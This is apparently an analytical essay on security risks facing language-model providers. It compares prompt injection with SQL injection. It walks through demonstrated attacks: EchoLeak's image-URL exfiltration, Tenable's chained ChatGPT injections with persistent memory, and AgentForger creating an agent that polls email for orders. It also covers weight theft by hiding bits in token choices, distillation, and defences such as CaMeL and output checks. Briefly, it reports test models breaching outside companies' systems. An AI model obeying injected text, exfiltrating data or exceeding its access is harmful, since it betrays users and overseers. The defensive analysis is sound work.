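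Collecting identity documents also creates a risk that they will leak. In October 2025 the chat company Discord said that a breach at one of its suppliers might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A chat provider that asked everyone for a passport would also tie names to conversations about illness, debt and divorce, and some people would stop asking about those subjects. It makes more sense to ask for identification only when someone wants a capability that could do serious damage. Providers could also delete the document once they have checked it and keep only a record that the customer passed.

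## Is prompt injection the old injection problem again?

In prompt injection, someone puts instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them while working for a user who has often done nothing wrong. Jailbreaking differs because the user is the one trying to get around the provider's rules. Web programmers had a problem similar to prompt injection, called SQL injection, and largely solved it by separating commands from data in database queries. That solution doesn't work inside a language model, but engineers can use the same idea to limit what the model can do after an injection succeeds. The usual fixes also still work for several related web flaws.

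### How web sites stopped database injection

Suppose a shop's web site looks up invoices by surname. Its program builds a command in SQL, the usual language for databases, by pasting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks. These are the commands that two different visitors produce:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE surname = 'Smith'
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE surname = '' OR 'a' = 'a'
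```

One visitor typed Smith, and the other typed `' OR 'a' = 'a`. The quotation mark at the start of the second entry ended the surname early, so the database treated the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", the database returned everybody's invoices.

With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE surname = ?`, and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it uses the surname. If an attacker enters `' OR 'a' = 'a`, the database searches for a customer with that literal surname and finds none. This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, and it still allows legitimate surnames that contain an apostrophe, such as O'Brien.

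David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre writes that SQL injection is now rare on web sites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. It can still happen when a programmer pastes text into a command, but the programmer knows exactly how to fix it.

### Why the same separation doesn't exist inside a model

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a blog post, and a stranger has left a comment under the post saying that any assistant reading the page should tell its user to log in again at a certain address. The service puts its own instructions, the user's request and the page into one context. The model uses all the earlier tokens to choose each new one, and it processes the comment's tokens with the same calculation as the request's. The model will probably ignore the comment because its provider has trained it to, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that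 it will.

Services do mark where each part of the context begins, and they train models to give priority to the provider and the user. But to the model, a marker is just another token that makes some continuations more likely than others. The question mark in a parameterised query is much stronger, because it determines which part of the database program will handle the surname. David C says that attempts to mark or detect instructions impose a distinction on a technology that has none, since for the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He therefore doubts that a complete fix will come.

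A complete separation would also prevent some of the things people want from an agent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, and so wants it to take instructions from a page. Ma and colleagues sorted their test requests by how much the user had left to outside text, and tried a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, with no added defence. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the text decided what the agent should do, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more precise kinds of request. A shop never needs its database to run a customer's surname as a command, so parameterised queries don't prevent anything the shop wants to do.

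### Demonstrations on live services

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it might retrieve the email along with confidential documents. The instructions then made Copilot put confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which delivered the data to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

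Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), published by another security company that November, describes seven weaknesses in ChatGPT. Not all of them are prompt injection.

| What Tenable found | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's browsing model followed instructions in the comments under a blog post | Prompt injection |
| It followed instructions on a site that appeared in its search results | Prompt injection |
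| A link could submit a prompt as soon as someone clicked it | A web request without the user's confirmation |
| The check on outgoing links trusted bing.com, whose links can lead to other sites | A redirect through a trusted site |
| The browsing model's answer could carry instructions to the main model | Prompt injection |
| The page hid some text from the user that the model could still read | A display bug |
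| An injection could save instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory | Prompt injection that lasts |

OpenAI had tried to protect users' private information by having ChatGPT pass web pages to a second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT and which had no access to the user's memories or conversation. But ChatGPT read SearchGPT's answers, so an attacker could use a web page to make SearchGPT end its answer with instructions for ChatGPT, which did have access to that information. Tenable combined this with the other weaknesses to leak a user's information, and used the memory trick to make the leak continue in later conversations.

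Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the weaknesses, though several of the attacks still worked on the newer GPT-5 when it published.

EchoLeak and Tenable's attacks were researchers' demonstrations. They prove that someone could have stolen data from a live service, but not that anyone did. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found injected instructions on public web pages, so people are evidently attempting such attacks, but the instructions alone don't show that any attack succeeded. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI thinks some attacks on AI browsers are likely to be permanent.

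### Why filters are weaker than they look

A filter is meant to detect an injection before the model reads it. If a filter stops each attempt with 99% probability, and the attempts are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 gets through. With a filter that stops 99.9%, the chance is still about 39%. A single comment on a popular blog can produce 500 attempts, because hundreds of readers may ask their assistants to summarise the page.

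Those attempts would not be fully independent, since a filter that catches the comment once will usually catch it again. This helps the provider against a careless attacker, but a patient one can change the wording after each failure, and a version that works once will probably keep working. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can express the same instruction in endless ways.

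Ma and colleagues measured how much rewording an injection helps an attacker. They had a language model write a new injection, try it on the defended agent, and revise it, with six rounds for each target. The only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped all the standard attacks, but 28% of the reworded ones succeeded. Against another filter, DataFilter, rewording raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4%. PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agent needed, and it cut completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model.

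Attackers with more resources succeed even more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues argue that testing against a fixed set of old attacks makes defences seem easier to build than they are. Ma and colleagues report that Nasr's attacks, which were adapted to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences tested. These are worst cases. Ma and colleagues note that Nasr's attackers could have the model's weights and full knowledge of the defence, whereas a stranger attacking ChatGPT has neither.

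A check in ordinary code can be much more reliable if its programmers know exactly what it should look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions, changing its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check that examined each answer before it reached the user let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Those secrets were in the prompt from the start, so the check could be written to look for them. Writing a check that recognises any private fact from someone's mailbox, in any wording, would be far harder.

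Training has improved models more than such filters have. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, with 949 attacks on each model and no added defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. This fits the test Anthropic commissioned, in which all 720 attempts failed. But Peters-Gill and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to each model, and they warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, citing a large adaptive test in which every leading model failed at least sometimes. Even a rate of 1.5% is high for a large service, because if 10,000 people's assistants read an attacker's page, about 150 of them would follow its instructions.

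### Containing a model that can be fooled

David C advises developers to assume that the model will sometimes fail and to limit what can happen when it does. They should consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, then restrict those tools with ordinary software that prompts cannot override. He also recommends recording failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early failures may serve as a warning.

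Willison (2026) considers a system dangerous if it combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". EchoLeak had all three, since Copilot could read company documents, it read a stranger's email, and an image address carried the data out. Removing any one of them would have stopped the theft. Willison thinks the way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, because an assistant that can't read private files or outside text is much less useful.

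OpenAI followed this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that blocks many of the routes by which data could leave ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February and its extension to personal accounts in June. With it on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so a request to an attacker's site never leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also switches off agent mode and deep research, which works through many sources to write a report. ChatGPT also cannot download files or show images from the web.

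Even so, OpenAI's help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, does not guarantee that data can't escape. Injected instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, and organisations can leave some connectors on. OpenAI says that most people don't need it. Willison likes the design because it doesn't rely on one model to detect whether another is following injected instructions, but he concludes that without the setting, ChatGPT does not offer robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI nearly agrees, writing that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address some risks of connecting ChatGPT to the network.

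**CaMeL.** A research design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025 comes closest to a parameterised query for agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants in a database. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain how CaMeL would handle such a request:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
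2. Ordinary software runs the program. The planning model never reads the records.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the records and writes the summary.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it uses a tool, it can check whether the data may go to that recipient.

If one applicant's record says to email the whole list to a stranger, the second model may well follow that instruction. But it can't send email, and the program has no step that sends the list to anyone except Julie. The attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by making it praise one applicant. If the program contains a choice, such as what to do when no applicants qualify, the data can also influence that choice.

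CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and change its plan, but CaMeL's planner has to write the program before any data arrives. The researchers therefore had to add descriptions of what each tool would return.

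In a separate security test, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from older models. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without CaMeL, so on this test CaMeL would have made it complete fewer tasks without improving its security. An adaptive attacker might change that result, and a bank might accept the lost tasks anyway to get a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's training.

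The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL worked much like Tenable's attack on ChatGPT. One agent put untrusted text into its request to another agent, whose planner treated it as an instruction from its user. After Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents send requests and data separately, no attacks succeeded, but performance on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points. One of these researchers, Ilia Shumailov, had also helped to design CaMeL, but a different group, Ma and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. Of the ten defences they tested, CaMeL protected best, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of five models.

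Less strict designs may suit a public service better. Progent limits an agent to the tools that the user's request seems to need. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points, and 7.7% of the adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded.

Prompt injection is a new risk by the test used for the others. Its general form is old, but parameterised queries have no effective equivalent for a general assistant. CaMeL is arguably an equivalent for an agent with a fixed job, such as filing invoices. But customers of a public service will also ask it to read a page and do what the page says, and CaMeL keeps them safe mainly by blocking such requests, whereas parameterised queries stop the attack without taking away anything customers want.

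### When a model's answer becomes part of a page

A model's output can also be used to attack the user's browser. *Web LLM attacks*, a tutorial by PortSwigger, which makes web-security tools, describes a hidden prompt that makes a model include JavaScript in its answer. If the site puts that answer straight into the page, the result is cross-site scripting, except that the code comes from the model rather than directly from an attacker.

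The usual remedy is escaping, which means replacing characters that have a special meaning to the browser. For example, the site turns each `<` into `&lt;` so that the browser displays code as text instead of running it. Escaping works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the text. Singh and colleagues match the risk of the browser running such code to a long-standing entry in the catalogue of software flaws. The risk is the same for a language-model service as for any other web site, and a provider can avoid most of it by treating its model's answers like comments from strangers.

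Chat services sometimes want to run code written by a model, so that a user can try out a small game or a calculator. They have to isolate this code, which OpenAI has had trouble doing. Goyal (2026) reports in *Do the Math* that a shared ChatGPT conversation could run an attacker's code in the account of any logged-in user who opened it. The code could read the user's private conversations and send them elsewhere. Willison (2026) traces the flaw in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* to a mathematics library on the main page, which accepted content from the supposedly isolated preview. OpenAI fixed the flaw in October 2026 and paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison thought rather low for such a serious flaw.

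The security company Check Point found a separate flaw in the same preview feature that bypassed Lockdown Mode. OpenAI had blocked the known ways for data to leave, but a window opened from the preview could escape the restrictions, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw in September. Any site that runs other people's code in a preview could make similar mistakes, and fixing them doesn't involve the model. But the mistakes matter more to a language-model provider, because a system designed to contain a model that follows injected instructions depends on ordinary web code being secure.

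### Agents as confused deputies

Programmers knew about the confused deputy problem long before they had agents. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to the folder where its owner kept billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. It should have used the user's permission, not its own, to write to a file the user had named.

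An agent with access to someone's mail can make the same mistake. In PortSwigger's example, a man asks an assistant to summarise his latest email, which contains a request to forward all his mail to someone called Peter. The assistant uses its own access to set up a forwarding rule that the sender had no right to create.

David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but not create a forwarding rule. This is a form of least privilege, the old principle of giving each program only the access it needs. It works well for summaries but less well when a user asks an agent to read an invoice and pay it, because that task requires both the stranger's text and the user's authority.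 The provider can ask the user to approve the payment, but people who see many such requests will eventually stop reading them.

PortSwigger also advises developers to have the connected application check permissions rather than rely on the model to do so. This works well for a shop's support assistant that can reach every customer's orders, because the order system can refuse to show one customer's orders to another. It does little for a personal agent, because the mail service receives a valid request with the owner's credentials and nothing in it shows that a stranger prompted it. Least privilege therefore needs adapting, and a fooled agent may do far more than a compiler that overwrites one file. The general problem of a program misusing its authority is an old one in a changed form, although the injection that often causes it is new.

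A flaw called AgentForger shows how much more damage an old mistake can do when an agent is involved. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, found it in the part of ChatGPT where employees build agents for their work. The flaw was a kind of cross-site request forgery, in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user never intended. In the classic case the request changes a password or transfers money, but this link contained instructions for a new agent, and ChatGPT carried them out as soon as the page opened.

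In Zenity's demonstration, the agent builder gave the new agent the connectors the victim had already approved and switched off the requirement to ask before sending email. The agent then checked the victim's inbox every five minutes for further orders from the attacker. The victim had clicked once and didn't need to keep the page open. The attack worked only on people who had access to the agent builder and had connected at least one service.

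OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, the company removed the part of the link that carried the instructions, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) made the flaw public on July 23.

Web programmers usually prevent request forgery by checking that a request came from the site's own page, or by asking the user to confirm it. Either measure would have stopped AgentForger, so the standard remedy still works. But one click could give an attacker lasting access to someone's mail and files, and that increase in damage is large enough to put this risk among those that carry over with changed terms. AgentForger also gives providers a reason to keep approval settings out of the model's reach,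 because approval offers no protection against text that can make the agent turn it off.

Strict limits on what an agent can reach are useful even when nobody is trying to trick it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had entered outside companies' systems (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*).

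## What is there to steal?

A thief who breaks into a web company can usually take customers' records, passwords, card details and source code. A model provider also has model weights, training methods and a model whose answers a rival may want to copy. Stealing weights or methods takes a break-in or an insider, but anyone with an account can collect answers.

These losses also differ in how much the company can repair afterwards.

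| What the thief takes | Does a site without a model have it? | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and API keys | Yes | Cancel them |
| Card details | Yes | Tell the banks, which replace the cards |
| Private messages and records | Yes | Warn the customers, though the information stays out |
| Source code | Yes | Replace any secrets in it and fix the flaws it reveals |
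| Training methods | No, but many companies have valuable know-how | Sue, or find better methods |
| Model weights | No | Sue, or train a better model |
| Large numbers of a model's answers | No, but rivals copy other sites' content | Close the accounts |

### Why one file is worth so much

Producing a model's weights takes huge amounts of text, skilled engineers and months of training on thousands of chips. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs. They still need chips to run the model on, and they need its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but RAND thinks a thief might work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less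 than half a cent per thousand tokens, so ten million tokens would cost under $50.

A stolen copy of a language model's weights can do most of what the original model does. A shop's source code is worth much less to a thief, who doesn't also get the shop's customers, stock or staff.

The provider also loses control of the copy. Account bans, rate limits and separate safety filters run on the provider's servers, so they don't protect a copy running elsewhere. The copy does keep the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, because that is part of the weights, but a thief can remove it with further training. Anthropic thinks this is probably easy. If the provider later finds a dangerous fault, it can't repair the stolen copy.

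Unauthorised use of a provider's own copy of a model is easier to end than use of a stolen copy. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a group of users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access meant for a contractor. Anthropic could cut them off because the model was still running on machines the company controlled.

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. It cites leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither needed a sophisticated attack. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and someone put them online. Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of an early customer.

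### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from known software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Only five are specific to AI. Two copy a model from its answers, and the other three involve flaws in machine-learning software, sabotaged components, and prompts that make a system run code. The other 33 could also be used against a bank, which supports Lai and Spring's argument that AI companies should first secure their conventional software.

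RAND then described five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tools that let staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
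| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network for weights not in public use; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It is especially difficult for a public service, because the provider can isolate spare copies of the model but must connect the working ones to customers.

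RAND rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but Anthropic had already said in its August risk report that its security did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of attacks, and that no leading developer met that standard. RAND and Anthropic therefore seem to agree that both companies are below SL4.

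Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, says stronger security would require isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow model development. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of companies' safety plans, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and that Anthropic did not seem on track to do so in time.

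Ordinary web companies can't reliably keep out a determined state either. RAND's examples include Operation Aurora, in which attackers took trade secrets from Google and other American companies.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights have one property that helps the defender: they are very large. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte (TB), or 8,000 gigabits, and a thief has a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second:

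8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

If the provider lets only 1,000 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, stealing the weights takes at least a day. A list of a million customers, at 200 bytes each, would still get out in 17 seconds. The limit gives the provider time to notice a theft of weights but does little to protect customer records.

Anthropic introduced preliminary data limits of this kind in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4. It described most of the other controls as established good practice, and the data limits as more specific to protecting weights. It hopes eventually to make the limits so strict that even a thief who had broken into much of the system would struggle to steal the weights before being caught.

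The provider can't reduce the limit on outgoing data to zero, because the service has to send answers to customers. If a 500-token answer is 2 kilobytes, 1,000 GB is enough for 500 million answers. An attacker who controls the model server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers, for example by using the choice between two equally natural words to encode a 0 or a 1. Accomplices with ordinary accounts would collect the answers and put the pieces together.

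*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to catch this. A model chooses its words partly at random, using numbers that a program generates from a starting value called a seed. If the provider fixes the seed, a second, better-protected server can repeat the calculation and see which word the model should have chosen. The two results sometimes differ even without an attack, for example because chips round numbers differently, so the check has to tolerate small deviations. An attacker can hide only a little information within that tolerance. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for theft, which would stretch the one-day theft to more than 200 days, by which time the provider might have replaced the model.

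Attackers can shorten that time by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief who is willing to repair the model afterwards can compress weights much further than a company that has to run them immediately. Making the weights 16 times smaller would cut 200 days to less than 13. Brown and colleagues repaired only fairly small models, so a thief might do better or worse with a leading one. They recommend adding a hidden mark to the weights, which can help trace a stolen copy but can't stop the theft.

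Checking answers also protects large files much better than small ones. According to *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), some attacks that hide only a few hundredths of a bit in each token go undetected for at least 250 answers. At 0.03 bits a token, an attacker using all 500 million daily answers would need almost three years to send one terabyte, but only about 17 answers to send a 256-bit encryption key.

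RAND's experts disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some thought they would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The later experiments support the first group's view that limits can slow theft, but they used models much smaller than the leading ones and don't show how such limits would affect a busy public service.

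Film studios, like model providers, guard large, valuable files that they can't recall after a leak. Providers can protect a model's weights with the same access controls, but they need to adapt them because the weights must stay in constant use to answer strangers' requests. One theft can also cost a provider far more than it would cost a studio.

### Insiders and what they know

An employee with permission to copy the weights can steal them without breaking in. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Some wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

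An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person must also approve the request, so a thief who takes over one employee's account still has to fool or recruit someone else. The permission expires automatically.

However, Anthropic's 2025 standard covered only "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to systems that process weights. It left out "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it and are therefore best placed to steal the weights. The two-person rule should still make theft harder for them.

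An insider may also want something other than weights. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room. Officials said the engineer wanted to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device around September 30 and saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

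If the charge is true, a limit on outgoing data would not have helped. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to training methods and lists 44 ways to steal them. A method may be spread over code, documents and people's memories, and a thief may learn enough from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND therefore considers methods harder to protect than weights.

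The main remedy for the theft of training methods is to tell each person only what their work requires, so that few people know a complete method. This makes it harder for researchers to help one another, which may slow the company down. Chip makers, drug companies and search companies face the same risk and have accepted a similar drawback to protect their know-how. The intruder who took design details from OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 could have done the same at any of them.

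### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't require the other model's weights. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most providers' terms forbid customers from using the answers to build a competitor.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The link between the accounts and the companies rests on Anthropic's private records, which outsiders can't check. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that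 in September 2026 the three agencies accused six China-based firms of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in the same way.

The companies' gain is harder to estimate. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would total 300 million tokens. DeepSeek has said it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost 50,000 times as many. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the originals.

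But a small number of good examples can matter late in training. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had greatly improved the reasoning of several smaller models with about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would be about 16 times as many. It seems reasonable to doubt that Claude's answers explain DeepSeek's success, but less reasonable to assume that MiniMax gained little.

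An answer is also more valuable if it includes the model's reasoning. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be one number, but the reasoning shows a student model how to reach it. Providers often hide the full reasoning from customers, partly for this reason. Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) describes a flaw that researchers at Xint found in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

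### Recovering a layer through the API

An outsider can sometimes recover some of a model's weights by querying it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

The last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token the model might write next. In Babbage the internal list has 2,048 numbers and the list of scores has tens of thousands, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same 2,048 basic patterns. After collecting somewhat more than 2,048 lists of scores, the researchers found that new ones added no new patterns, so they knew the size of the internal list. They also used the patterns to recover the layer itself, apart from an unknown mathematical transformation that doesn't change the model's answers.

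OpenAI's API returned only the top few scores, but customers could raise or lower any token's score. By raising the scores of different tokens in turn, the researchers could get scores for all of them. They also found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal list and estimated that extracting the model's last layer would cost less than $2,000.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the attack. OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two features in the way the attack needed, which also made some legitimate experiments harder. The attack had only reached the model's last layer, and most of a model's ability lies in the many layers before it.

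This risk is new, because a site without a model has no weights to reveal. It is much less serious than many of the old risks, since a small change to the API stopped the known attack or made it far more expensive.

### Why the remedies for scraping are weaker

Web sites have long dealt with scrapers, programs that copy large numbers of pages. A travel site may collect an airline's fares, or a new directory may copy an old one. A site can limit each visitor's requests, look for accounts that share a payment card or network, and forbid copying in its terms. Model providers use the same three measures against distillation, which is training another model on their model's output.

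Rate limits are less effective because the distiller can spread the questions over many accounts. Anthropic's figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account. Over 30 days that would be 22 a day, which many honest customers exceed. Banning an account also disrupts a distiller less than someone copying a directory, who needs every entry, because the distiller can replace a lost question with a similar one.

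Linking accounts works better, because 24,000 accounts with the same habits are easier to notice than one. But the accused companies used commercial proxy services that mixed traffic from different sources, and a legitimate business may also send millions of similar questions.

Contract terms help mainly against a company that a court can reach. In 2022, for example, LinkedIn won a ruling that the American analytics firm hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms by scraping profiles. A Chinese company that buys access through a reseller under false names is much harder to sue, and the provider must first prove who trained on the model's answers.

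An airline can hide some fares from scrapers and still sell tickets, but a model provider sells the answers that the distiller wants. If the price is $10 per million tokens, sixteen million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $320,000, a small fraction of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. The provider could make its answers shorter or less detailed, but honest customers would get worse answers too.

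Distillation is therefore a changed form of scraping, a risk that any large web site faces, though it is almost a new risk. A rival can now copy part of a model's ability rather than just a set of pages. Defences against scraping have never stopped every copier, but they still make distillation slower and more expensive.

### A trade secret or a public danger?

If weights are just another trade secret, the provider can decide how much to spend on protecting them, because it paid for the training and will lose customers if a rival gets the model for free. Models also go out of date quickly, so a stolen one may lose much of its commercial value within a year. Some developers publish their weights, and RAND sees no point in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download.

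The public-safety argument is that a stolen model could do harm outside its provider's control. A copy that can help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid remains dangerous after customers have moved on to a better model. Since 2023, Anthropic has promised stronger protection against theft once its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. Other developers have adopted similar rules, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on securing model weights in 11 company policies.

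The public-safety argument depends on how much more capable the stolen model is than those already available. Stealing a model slightly better than a free one would add little danger. The argument is more convincing for models that can do serious harm and have no free equivalent, because the provider's filters and bans protect the public only while people have to use the provider's copy. None of the break-ins described earlier is known to have reached a leading provider's weights, so the argument rests on what a thief could do with them.

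The two views lead to different policies. The provider bears the commercial loss from a theft, but much of the harm from misuse would fall on people who never bought its service. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do a lot more and should be required to.

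## What do incident records show?

Incident records from 2025 and 2026 mostly show familiar lapses, such as unpatched software, suppliers with weak security and missing access controls. They are much less informative about language-model providers, because almost all of them count flaws in software packages, breaches at companies that use AI, or rewards paid to researchers. The best-known attempt to rank the risks of language models comes from OWASP, the community project for software security.

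### The OWASP list of 2026

OWASP published its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications 2026 on August 3. It had ranked the risks in earlier editions entirely by the votes of people who build, attack and defend such systems. This time it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The security company ReversingLabs, which interviewed the list's founder, Steve Wilson, reports that OWASP's classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of the incidents, or 86%. Votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and incidents for one quarter.

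| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | In brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes a model follow instructions it should not |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaches someone who should not have it |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | A model has more tools, access or freedom than its task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model or component from elsewhere is faulty or doctored |
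| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with what a model learns from or looks up |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use computing or money without a limit |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | People or programs act on a false answer |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | The model's instructions or tool descriptions leak |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Faults in the search system that finds text for the model |
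| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | A program uses a model's answer without checking it |

Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places. Excessive agency rose three, and in its case the votes matched the incidents. Larry Maccherone, a software founder whom ReversingLabs interviewed, does not dispute the incidents but disagrees with the remedy, arguing that an AI system needs more freedom to act if it is to find and repair its own faults.

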